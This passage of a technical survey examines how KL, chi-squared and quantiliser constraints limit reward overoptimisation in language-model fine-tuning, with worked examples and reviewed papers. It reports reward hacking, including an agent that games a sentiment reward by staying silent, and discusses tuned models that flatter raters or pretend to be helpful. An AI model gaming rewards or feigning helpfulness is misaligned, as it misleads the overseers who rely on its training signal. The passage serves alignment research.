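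KL divergence alone still doesn't predict when a model will overoptimise. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports training Pythia models with a reward for varied output instead of a penalty for distance from a reference policy. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely at KL divergences similar to those that the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models reached without immediate collapse. Runs with a well-tuned KL penalty stayed stable.

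### How reward errors carry over to the tuned model

A different measure of distance gives a direct limit on the damage. Let e(y) be the proxy reward of response y minus its true reward. We know how large e is on the reference policy's responses, because those are the ones that people judged, and we want to know how large it is on the tuned model's responses. Reweighting turns one average into the other:

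E_π[|e|] = E_ref[w × |e|].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Therefore

E_π[|e|] ≤ √(E_ref[w²] × E_ref[e²]).

The first factor is the average squared density ratio, which also determines the effective sample size in importance sampling. The second is the reward model's mean squared error on reference responses, which is 0.001 × 4² = 0.016 in the example.

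| β | Average squared ratio | Largest possible average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 73 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 0.25 | 933 | 3.86 | 3.86 |

The bound becomes nearly exact as beta falls, because it is tight when the density ratio is largest where the error is. Optimising a mistaken reward tends to produce this worst case by raising the density ratio of responses that the reward model scores too highly.

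KL divergence can't replace the average squared ratio here. Suppose a reward model has a mean squared error of 0.01, all of it from overrating one response by 100 points, and that response has a reference probability of one in a million. If a policy raises that probability to 10% and keeps the other responses in proportion, the reward model's average error under the policy is 10 points and the KL divergence is about 1.1. If the response's reference probability is instead one in 10 billion, the average error can reach 1,000 points with the same mean squared error, but the KL divergence only rises to about 2. The average squared ratio rises from 10,000 to 100 million, so its square root grows 100-fold, as the average error does. Limiting the reward model's outputs would rule out such extreme overestimates, but KL divergence would still understate the risk from rare responses because it uses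 the logarithm of the ratio.

The bound also applies to best-of-n, whose density ratio never exceeds n. Its average squared ratio can't exceed n either, so the average error is at most √n times the root-mean-square error on reference responses. In the example, this limit is 0.51 for 16 draws. The true reward of best-of-n peaks at about 1.91, with around 38 draws, and falls to 0.74 at 1,000 draws, when best-of-n selects D most of the time. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes earlier theoretical work that found, more generally, that best-of-n overoptimises when n is large and the reward model's error is fixed. That work proposed a chi-squared penalty as the remedy.

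### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, built this kind of penalty into DPO. Write C for the average squared ratio and ε² for the mean squared error on reference responses. For any positive β,

√(C × ε²) ≤ βC/2 + ε²/(2β).

The tuned model's true reward is therefore at least its proxy reward minus βC/2, minus a term that doesn't depend on the policy. If we maximise the proxy reward with a penalty of βC/2, we are maximising a guaranteed minimum for the true reward. This is a form of pessimism, in which the model gets credit only for the part of its proxy reward that the data can support. (Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so the actual proof uses errors in those differences.)

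Turning the penalty into a loss for pairs takes one more step. With a pure chi-squared penalty, the optimal policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and then the reward can't be recovered from the density ratio as in DPO. Huang and colleagues therefore keep the KL penalty as well. At the optimum, the reward equals

β × (w + log w) + a constant for each prompt,

and the constant cancels within a pair, as before. The new loss is DPO's with log w replaced by w + log w, plus a limit on how large the difference between two implied rewards can get. For responses that become rarer, the logarithm dominates and the loss behaves like DPO's. For responses that become much more common, w dominates, and the density ratio grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially.

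This keeps the ratio small. Let R be the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. Density ratios average 1 under the reference policy, so at least one response has a ratio w of 1 or less, and its w + log w is then at most 1. For any other response, w + log w can be at most R/β higher. The largest ratio is therefore at most 1 + R/β, whereas under a KL penalty alone the limit is exp(R/β). In the example at β = 0.25, the two limits are 17 and 8.9 million.

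| β | D's probability, KL | True reward, KL | D's probability, chi-squared and KL | True reward, chi-squared and KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1.03 | 0.3% | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 26.6% | 1.16 | 0.6% | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 96.6% | 0.07 | 1.2% | 1.36 |
| 0.06 | 100% | 0.00 | 4.2% | 1.91 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 | 20.5% | 1.59 |

Comparing the two penalties at the same beta is unfair, because adding the chi-squared term makes the penalty much stronger. The combined penalty does much better than KL at β = 0.25 but worse at β = 1, where the policy barely moves from the reference. A fairer test is to compare the best results over all values of beta, which are 1.24 for KL and 1.91 for the combined penalty. The combined penalty is also better at equal KL divergence. When both policies have a divergence of about 2.3, the true reward is 1.11 with KL and 1.91 with the combined penalty.

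The example favours the chi-squared penalty, though, because the reward model's only error is on the rarest response. If D deserved its reward of 4, the penalty would mostly hinder tuning, and developers would have to lower beta to about 0.002 to give D 97% of the probability. The penalty limits increases in the probability of rare responses, whether they are exploits or good answers.

### What the coverage theorem promises

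Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their method comes close to any policy that the data cover well. For a comparison policy with average squared ratio C, the shortfall in true reward is at most a constant times

V × exp(2R) × √(C × log(number of candidate policies) / n),

where n is the number of comparisons and V limits the differences between implied rewards. This form of the bound omits a term for the chosen probability of failure and assumes a beta suited to the comparison policy. For a policy that always answers with C, the average squared ratio is about 10. For one that always answers with D, it is 1,000, so matching it to the same accuracy takes about 100 times as many comparisons. DPO's guarantees require global coverage, even when the policy we want to match is well covered.

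In the paper's example, a safe response has a reference probability of one half and a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The n comparisons often contain neither rare response, so the fitted reward model may confuse the two. If it does, a model tuned with a KL penalty puts a lot of probability on the zero-reward response unless beta is above about 1/(2 log n), which is 0.05 for 10,000 comparisons. With the combined penalty, a beta of around 1/√n, or 0.01, is safe, so the tuned model can learn more from the well-covered responses without this risk.

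The theorem makes the fairly strong assumptions that the pairs come from the reference policy, preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the network can represent the optimal policy, and training finds the minimum of the loss. Even when these hold, exp(2R) is about 3,000 for rewards that span four points, and the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of exp(2R). The best beta depends on unknown quantities, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data. They also prove that no method can have a guarantee of this kind for arbitrary preferences, since these can be circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A).

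### Results on summarisation

The experiment used Pythia-1B on the Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as judge. The table gives win rates against a baseline, averaged over three training runs.

| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared and KL | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
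| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO performs very badly with a beta of 0.005, while the chi-squared version gets only slightly worse. But both methods get their best result at the same standard setting, where the difference between them is well within the noise. The experiment therefore shows that a bad choice of beta or too much training does much less harm with the new loss, but it doesn't show that the new loss produces a better model once developers have tuned the settings. The new loss also doesn't eliminate overoptimisation, since its win rate at β = 0.05 fell by eight points between the second and fourth passes. Two values of beta are too few to compare the methods' best results properly, and the example suggests that the methods may need quite different values.

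### Weighting pairs by the density ratio

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace the problem to how DPO restrains the model. When the gap in log ratios is small, the DPO loss is approximately

log 2 − β × gap/2 + β² × gap²/8.

The second term increases the gap, and the third, the squared term, limits it. If the pairs come from the current model, the gradient of the average squared gap points in the same direction as that of a KL penalty. DPO's pairs come from a fixed dataset, so this match disappears as the model moves away from that data. The squared term then restrains the model only on responses in the dataset, and it can even shift probability toward responses outside it.

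Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by w(preferred) × w(rejected), so that training on a fixed dataset approximates training on pairs from the current model. This is importance sampling, which often produces enormous weights, so they cap the product. (Their printed formula takes the larger of the product and the cap, but an upper limit requires the smaller.) A cap of about 2.7 worked best in their tests.

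Weighting can't restore responses that the dataset lacks, but it seems to work by gradually halting training as pairs lose weight. A pair loses weight when DPO makes both of its responses less likely. If both ratios fall to 0.1, the pair's weight is 0.01 and it contributes almost nothing. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as implicit early stopping. A KL penalty also acted like early stopping in the original gold-model experiments.

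They tuned Llama 3.2 3B to summarise posts, with a gold reward model as the judge. At β = 0.01, their method and the chi-squared loss avoided the decline, while DPO and the other variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse. The results on dialogue and instructions were less consistent:

| Method | Anthropic dialogue, win rate | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | MT-Bench, score |
|---|---|---|---|
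| DPO | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| Chi-squared and KL | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| Importance-weighted DPO | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

These runs used a beta of 0.05 by default. The same beta does not regularise every loss equally, so the chi-squared loss's weak results on dialogue and MT-Bench may only mean that this setting regularised it too strongly.

### When the comparisons come from another model

When preference data come from other models, the density ratio to the reference policy no longer measures how well the data cover the tuned model's responses. The error-transfer bound still holds if the data distribution replaces the reference policy in both the ratio and the mean squared error.

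*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) gives an example in which an initial model assigns three responses equal probability. The dataset covers the best response well but hardly includes the worst. If labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model and two responses differ in reward by one point, labellers choose the worse one 27% of the time. If the worst response appears in only one comparison and the labeller happens to choose it, tuning raises its probability. Rashidinejad and Tian call this Type I reward hacking.

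When the preference pairs don't come from the reference policy, tuning can provably lose more than 0.15 points of true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least 10%. The result covers DPO and IPO at any strength of penalty, and the chi-squared loss when beta is at most 1/3. In the models considered, no response can be more than 2.7 times as likely as another. Starting from equal probabilities, the density ratio to the reference policy therefore never exceeds about 1.7, which would count as harmless under any penalty. But if the bad response makes up 1% of the data and tuning raises its probability to 58%, its ratio to the data distribution is 58. This doesn't contradict the theorem about chi-squared preference optimisation, which assumes that the pairs come from the reference policy.

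Type II reward hacking is the reverse: the initial model already favours a very good response that is rare in the dataset, but by chance a comparison marks it as rejected, so tuning makes the model worse. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that this can happen with the same methods, and that adding a likelihood loss to DPO doesn't rule it out. A reliable defence has to account for how much evidence supports each comparison, as well as how far the model has moved from the initial model.

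Their method, POWER-DL, has a separate defence against each type. For Type I, it drops the divergence penalty and chooses a policy that does well even under unfavourable rewards consistent with the data, adding a weighted entropy term that favours spreading probability out. For Type II, it adjusts the preference labels during training so that unreliable comparisons gradually lose influence and the model stays closer to its starting point on them. POWER-DL beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, and it kept or improved scores on school mathematics in settings where DPO sometimes lowered them. The two defences conflict, because keeping the model close to its initial behaviour where comparisons are poorly supported also preserves any faults it started with.

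## What closeness to the base model guarantees in theory

Closeness to the base model gives its strongest guarantee when it limits the largest density ratio. Let h(y) be the harm that response y does, which is zero or more, and suppose tuning makes no response more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Then

E_π[h] = E_ref[w × h] ≤ (1/q) × E_ref[h].

If no density ratio exceeds 10, the tuned model does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the reference policy. The bound covers every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, and doesn't require an accurate reward model.

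### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed a decision rule around this bound. A q-quantiliser ranks the options in a trusted distribution by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the options' relative probabilities. Options in that fraction become up to 1/q times as likely, and the rest get probability zero. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), this limits harm to 10 times the trusted distribution's harm when q is 10%, and to 100 times when q is 1%.

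In the example with four responses, C and D together make up exactly the top 10% of the reference policy's output. D has a proxy reward of 4 but a true reward of 0.

| q | Largest possible ratio | Probability of D | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1% | 2.02 | 1.98 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10% | 2.20 | 1.80 |
| 0.002 | 500 | 50% | 3.00 | 1.00 |
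| 0.001 | 1,000 | 100% | 4.00 | 0.00 |

We can predict the last column by treating the reward model's overestimates as the harm. The reward model overestimates by 0.004 points on average under the reference policy, so a quantiliser's average overestimate is at most 0.004/q. At q = 0.1, the true reward is therefore at least 2.02 − 0.04 = 1.98, which is the exact value here. *Another view of quantilizers* derives the rule by assuming that an adversary may choose any true reward that the reward model doesn't overestimate by much on average. Under that assumption, a quantiliser gets the best guaranteed result.

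A quantiliser gets the highest proxy reward possible for a given guarantee against unknown harms. If a policy makes some response t times as likely as the reference policy does, an adversary can put all the harm on that response, and the policy then does t times as much harm as the reference policy. No policy can therefore guarantee a limit on this multiple that is lower than its largest ratio. Among policies with the same largest ratio, the one with the highest proxy reward raises the probability of the top-scoring responses as far as the limit allows, as a quantiliser does. Best-of-10 sampling also keeps every ratio below 10, but its average proxy reward in the example is only 1.67.

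*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilisation's guarantee depends on the hidden effects being harmful. Suppose 99% of the reference policy's responses have a hidden harm of 1 and the other 1% have a hidden benefit of 99, so the average is zero. A quantiliser that discards the beneficial responses keeps only harmful ones. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, copying the reference policy is the only approach with any guarantee. If benefits are unlimited but harms are not, the best guarantee comes from either copying the reference policy or pure optimisation.

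Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. A 0.1-quantiliser that makes ten separate choices can make a particular sequence 10 billion times as likely, so the risk can grow by that factor if disaster requires ten unusual trades in a row. If each choice does its own harm and the harms add up, the total is still at most 10 times the trusted distribution's. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisers to many-step decisions by assuming this additive kind of harm, as an unknown penalty at each step. For a language model, choosing from the top tenth of whole responses is therefore much safer than choosing from the top tenth of tokens at every position.

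Carey tested quantilisers on a driving task, a hopping robot and video pinball, using networks trained on the best-scoring human demonstrations. The quantilisers achieved higher true reward than agents trained to maximise the proxy. A quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, at q = 0.01, and on the other two tasks the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task that satisfied the theorem's conditions, so these results provide little evidence about the guarantee.

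*Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that nobody knows where a trusted distribution would come from or how to choose q. Lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. In the table, the proxy reward rises at every step, even the last, where the true reward falls to zero.

### How far a KL limit lets a rare harm grow

A limit on KL divergence is weaker because KL averages the log ratio instead of limiting its largest value. Suppose the reference policy produces some harmful kind of response with probability x. The highest probability y that a policy can give it within a KL limit is the solution to

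y log(y/x) + (1 − y) log((1 − y)/(1 − x)) = KL limit.

The left side is the smallest KL divergence from the base model that can raise the probability of harm from x to y. Tuning reaches this minimum by multiplying the probabilities of all harmful responses by one factor and those of all harmless responses by another. Making harm certain requires a KL divergence of at least log(1/x). *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses the same equation for worst cases in a different problem.

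| Probability under the reference policy | KL limit of 0.1 | KL limit of 1 | KL limit of 10 | Ratio limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 100% | 1% |
| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% | 0.001% |
| One in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% | 0.000001% |

With a KL limit of 1, making the harm a million times rarer under the reference policy reduces its highest possible probability by less than a factor of four. The limit therefore gives weak protection if rarer harms are also more severe. If a harm has a one-in-a-billion probability under the reference policy and subtracts a billion points, that policy loses one point on average. A ratio limit of 10 allows an average loss of 10 points, while a KL limit of 1 allows about 59 million.

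KL divergences in practice can be much larger than 1. The smaller of Song and colleagues' HyPO summarisers had a KL divergence of 27, which is more than enough for a one-in-a-billion harm to become certain. Because KL divergence is the average log density ratio, at least one of the model's responses must have had a density ratio of e²⁷ or more, which is over 500 billion. Most of the change was probably harmless wording, but neither the KL bound nor the ratio bound distinguishes harmless changes from harmful ones.

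These are worst cases, and a KL limit can guarantee more under extra conditions. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares the probability that a model copies a protected work with the probability for a model that never saw the work. A limit on the largest ratio between the two models directly limits the probability of copying. If the log ratio is nearly always close to its average, a KL limit gives a similar bound with an added term for the exceptions. In the earlier 500-token example, the log ratio has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2.2, so it stays below 6.9 in about 98% of responses. The probability of a harm is then at most about 1,000 times what it was before tuning, plus about 2 percentage points, however rare the harm was.

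*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that even a model that satisfies a ratio limit meant to prevent copying can enable users to copy works verbatim.

If the reward is bounded and training reaches the optimum, a KL penalty also limits every density ratio. That limit is loose when beta is small.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

If the reward has no upper limit, what closeness to the base model guarantees depends on the size of the rarest overestimates. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, such as exp(−t) or exp(−t/100). In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as true reward plus error and prove that when the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL divergence from the base model arbitrarily close to zero.

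The proof constructs such a policy. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy. For a large t, the new policy raises this probability to 10/t. These responses alone add at least 10 to the average proxy reward, because each has an error above t. The KL divergence is roughly 10/t times the log of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The log grows much more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

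| t | Chance of exceeding t, before | Chance after | KL divergence | Most that true reward can gain | KL if the tail were exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 0.55 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.002 | 0.07 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 0.008 | 10.0 |

The fifth column assumes that true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so a policy can't raise its average by more than √(2 × KL). Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that the average of a light-tailed quantity can't change much when the KL divergence is small. The policy therefore gains at least 10 points of proxy reward and almost no true reward, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. The last column uses an exponential tail instead. The log of the ratio then grows as fast as t, so the same gain always requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats (the unit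 of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

The result also applies to language models, because a model can represent any distribution over finished texts with suitable token probabilities. But the theorem proves only that these policies exist. In the bottom row, the reference policy produces the exploited responses once in 10²¹ samples, so ordinary training would never sample one unless the model generalised from milder exploits. Kwa and colleagues also expect that training on the penalised objective would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, so true reward could still rise.

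The KL penalty does work when errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward. The paper's printed proof appears circular at its last step, but independence gives a simple argument. The reweighting factor exp((true reward + error)/β) splits into a factor for the true reward and a factor for the error. Tuning therefore changes the distribution of true reward exactly as it would if the reward model were perfect. If both parts are standard normal, tuning at β = 0.5 raises the proxy reward by 4 points and the true reward by 2, and a smaller beta raises both further. (For an optimum to exist at every beta, the tails have to be thinner than exponential.)

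Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker ones that sound sufficient are not. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward is standard normal and the reward model is unbiased at every level of quality. It makes large errors on responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, and none on the others. Responses with extremely high proxy rewards are then almost all mediocre ones with a lucky error. Their average true reward approaches 1 as the threshold rises, however good the best responses are. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the selection favours the best of the noisy responses.)

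Quantilisers can also fail to improve on the reference policy when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Choosing at random among responses above a proxy threshold is quantilising. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average true reward of such responses falls back to the reference policy's as the threshold rises. Taylor's bound on harm still holds, but it doesn't guarantee any benefit.

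### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores on the Llama responses looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but consistent with a light tail.

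They also used a method designed for finding jailbreaks to search for token sequences that Starling scores too highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain only 0.02 points of reward, which is very little for a KL divergence of 13.

This evidence is reassuring for ordinary responses but weak for the far tail. A sample of 16,000 provides almost no information about responses that appear once in a billion draws, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The tests also measured the tail of the scores, and Kwa and colleagues infer the tail of the errors from it.

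If the tails are light, heavy-tailed error can't explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and true quality are dependent, so that features which earn undeserved reward also make responses worse, as with D in the four-response example. Bounding the reward would rule out catastrophic Goodhart, but it wouldn't remove this dependence, and in some tasks it would create a new error. For example, capping a trading agent's reward would remove any incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

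### A base model that only imitates trusted people

All the guarantees so far compare the tuned model with the base model, so they are only as good as the base model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that developers have a base model that learned to predict people, not a trusted policy to stay close to.

Prediction training minimises the forward KL, KL(people ‖ model), which barely penalises the model for giving some probability to things people never do. Tuning then limits KL(tuned model ‖ base model). Together, these don't limit KL(tuned model ‖ people), because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose trusted people would never give response D, but the base model gives it 0.1% of the time and otherwise matches them perfectly. KL(people ‖ base model) is then 0.001. Tuning at β = 1 raises D to 2.5%, with KL(tuned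 model ‖ base model) at 0.34, but KL(tuned model ‖ people) is infinite because people never give D.

Cohen and colleagues argue that this gap is unavoidable for a careful imitator in unfamiliar situations. They study an idealised imitator that considers every computer program as a possible explanation of human behaviour. A program's prior probability halves with each extra bit of length, and the imitator updates by Bayes' rule. For any program that predicts people well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then starts pursuing high proxy reward. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two programs, so if the second is Δ bits longer, the imitator must give it at least 2^−Δ times the first program's probability until the event occurs.

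A tuned model can switch to acting like the second program once the event occurs. Since the imitator already gives that behaviour a share of at least 2^−Δ, the total KL divergence is at most Δ bits, or 0.69 × Δ nats. If the switch takes 100 bits to describe, the divergence is at most 69 nats over the agent's whole lifetime. Song and colleagues' larger DPO summariser had the same KL divergence over a single summary.

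The number Δ depends on how simply a program can describe the reward, the event and one other quantity related to the history, not on how well-behaved the people were. More data helps only because simple events occur in it, so the events yet to occur are more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

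The idealised imitator ignores computing time, which limits what the theorem implies for real models. A program that searches through all policies for a high-reward one is short but impossible to run, and there is no obvious reason why a neural network would give it much weight. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is unrealistic, but argue that increasingly careful and open-minded predictors may approach the same problem.

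They still prefer KL divergence to the obvious alternatives. Under a limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability moves, only the responses with the highest proxy reward become more likely. A limit of 0.1 would let D rise from 0.1% to 10.1%, or from 0% to 10% if D were impossible under the base model. A finite KL divergence at least ensures that any response with zero probability under the base model still has zero probability after tuning.

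### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open pretrained model. An agent played a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral generated the student's lines and was also the teacher's base model. After each reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the student's language. The agent had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation, instead of a penalty.

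With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which gives a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it couldn't force silence as reliably, but it used almost all of its budget trying to.

GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the transcripts with those in which the untuned base model played the teacher. It rated the tuned teacher better in 15.3% of comparisons with the 10-nat budget and 11.3% with the 20-nat budget. When it compared the two tuned teachers directly, it rated the 20-nat teacher better in 17.7% of comparisons.

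With a budget of 10 nats, tuning can make a model always show a behaviour that the base model shows once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They infer that their base model, Mixtral, overestimates the probability of simple behaviour that people rarely show. But they didn't measure how often such silence occurs in the training data, and web text contains plenty of broken transcripts and empty fields, so Mixtral may have been predicting the web accurately.

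The experiment does not test the most worrying step. The theorem concerns behaviour that is simple because it can be described as "maximise the reward", whereas silence was simple for a different reason. Cohen and colleagues also ran only three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little. The decline in quality is unsurprising, since the sentiment score is a crude reward, but it is informative that the decline required so little KL divergence.

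### Total KL and KL per token

Ten nats of KL divergence over 256 tokens averages only 0.04 nats per token, but most of the agent's divergence from the base model came in the first few replies. After several empty turns, more empty turns were likely under the base model too, so continuing added almost no divergence.

Cohen and colleagues also varied the length of the conversation while keeping the total KL budget fixed. In longer conversations, the KL divergence per token was lower, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. The agent had more time to benefit from the switch after using the KL divergence needed to make it.

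The bound on rare harms leads to the same conclusion because it depends on the KL divergence over a whole episode. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over a 10,000-token task. That is enough for the tuned model to take, with certainty, any course of action that had a probability above about 10⁻⁴³ under the base model. Longer tasks therefore need a lower limit per token to keep the same guarantee.

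Limiting the divergence of each training update can also leave room for a large total divergence from the starting policy. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026) gives an example with Gaussian policies that move the same distance in the same direction at every update. After K updates, the divergence from the starting policy is K² times that of a single update. A hundred updates of 0.01 nats each therefore produce a divergence of 100 nats, although the individual divergences sum to only 1 nat.

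### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks the person for help.

Suppose three plausible models give actions A, B and C these probabilities:

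| | A | B | C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Second model | 60% | 39% | 1% | – |
| Third model | 65% | 35% | 0% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% |

An ordinary average of the three would give C a probability of 0.33%, which tuning could amplify. The pessimistic imitator gives C a probability of zero, so no policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can choose C.

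If the set contains the true model of the person, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the person. Ordinary imitation does not guarantee this. Like any KL limit, though, this one protects poorly against harms that the person sometimes causes.

The set of models must be large to include the true one with high probability, but a larger set makes the imitator more cautious, because its models disagree more and it asks for help more often. In theory, these requests become rare over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But nobody knows how to compute the imitator for a real language model. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend an ensemble of networks where mistakes could be catastrophic, because its members might all miss the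 same possibility.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) develops a more practical related method. It draws a response from a group of models and is more likely to accept it when even the lowest probabilities the models assign to it are reasonably high. After a set number of rejections, it abstains. The method aims to be nearly as safe as the safest models in the group, without requiring anyone to identify them. It will abstain most of the time unless the group has enough safe models that overlap in what they would write.

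### Helpful, or pretending to be helpful

Reweighting can also go wrong when every response in training looks good. A pretrained model predicts text by many kinds of writer, so rewarding helpful responses changes which writers it imitates. In *Interactions with other approaches*, part of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues note that the tuned model might represent "a very helpful AI" or "an AI pretending to be helpful". Both fit the reward equally well, so we can't tell from the reward which one the model has learned.

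Bayes' rule shows how much closeness helps. Suppose the base model gives sincere writers 99 times as much weight as pretenders. If both get the same reward, tuning leaves the odds at 99 to 1 for any β. But if pretenders flatter the raters and get one point more, their share rises to 36% at β = 0.25 and to over 99% at β = 0.1. A strong KL penalty therefore preserves the base model's weighting of writers, which is reassuring only if pretenders were rare to begin with. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises the same concern about quantilisers. Asking for ever more impressive answers favours improbable writers, possibly including a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist.

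Hubinger and colleagues suggest making the reward the log of a person's estimated probability that the response has the desired property. If raters give sincere responses a 90% chance of being helpful and pretended ones 99%, tuning at β = 1 raises the odds of a pretended response relative to a sincere one by only 10%. If developers can't use such estimates, a bounded reward at least limits the shift. Developers can also train a model to predict the reward of its own output and then request a moderately high reward, which works like a quantiliser. Requesting a reward far above anything in the training data would remove that protection.

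These measures limit how far tuning can favour pretenders, but they don't show whether the model is imitating one. They also depend on the assumption that tuning reweights the base model's predictions. Hubinger and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, and regard mode collapse as a sign that trained models depart from the reweighting formula.

They add that mode collapse might make models safer. Pretraining lets a model say things that no person would say, as Cohen and colleagues also stress. If human approval measures how likely a person would be to write a response, tuning penalises exactly those responses. This protection depends on raters recognising inhuman behaviour, so it would fail against a model that successfully pretends to be human.

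## Do models kept closer to the base model hack their reward less?

In experiments, penalising a model for moving away from the reference policy often prevents the worst reward hacking. But a penalised model usually learns less overall, including less of the useful behaviour, and few experiments check whether it hacks less than an unpenalised model with the same amount of real improvement.

The answer also depends on what "closer" means. It can mean that the tuned model has a small measured divergence from the reference policy, that its training loss includes a term for predicting ordinary text or reference responses, or that training aims at a chosen target distribution instead of the highest reward. Most of the evidence is about measured divergence.

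### Chi-squared and KL penalties compared

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. The proxy reward must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, since otherwise it would not be a sensible proxy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

They prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward. If r is the correlation under the base policy, and each gain is measured in standard deviations of its own reward under that policy, then

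true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)].

In the example with four responses, where D's proxy reward of 4 is a mistake, r is 0.98. In points of reward, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.49 at β = 1, and the actual gain is 0.54. At β = 0.25, it allows a loss of 0.43, which is what happens. Developers who know r can therefore rule out hacking whenever the right-hand side of the bound is positive.

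Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in a traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, an insulin-dosing simulator, a small gridworld and a language model. For the language model, a large reward model supplied the "true" reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
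|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
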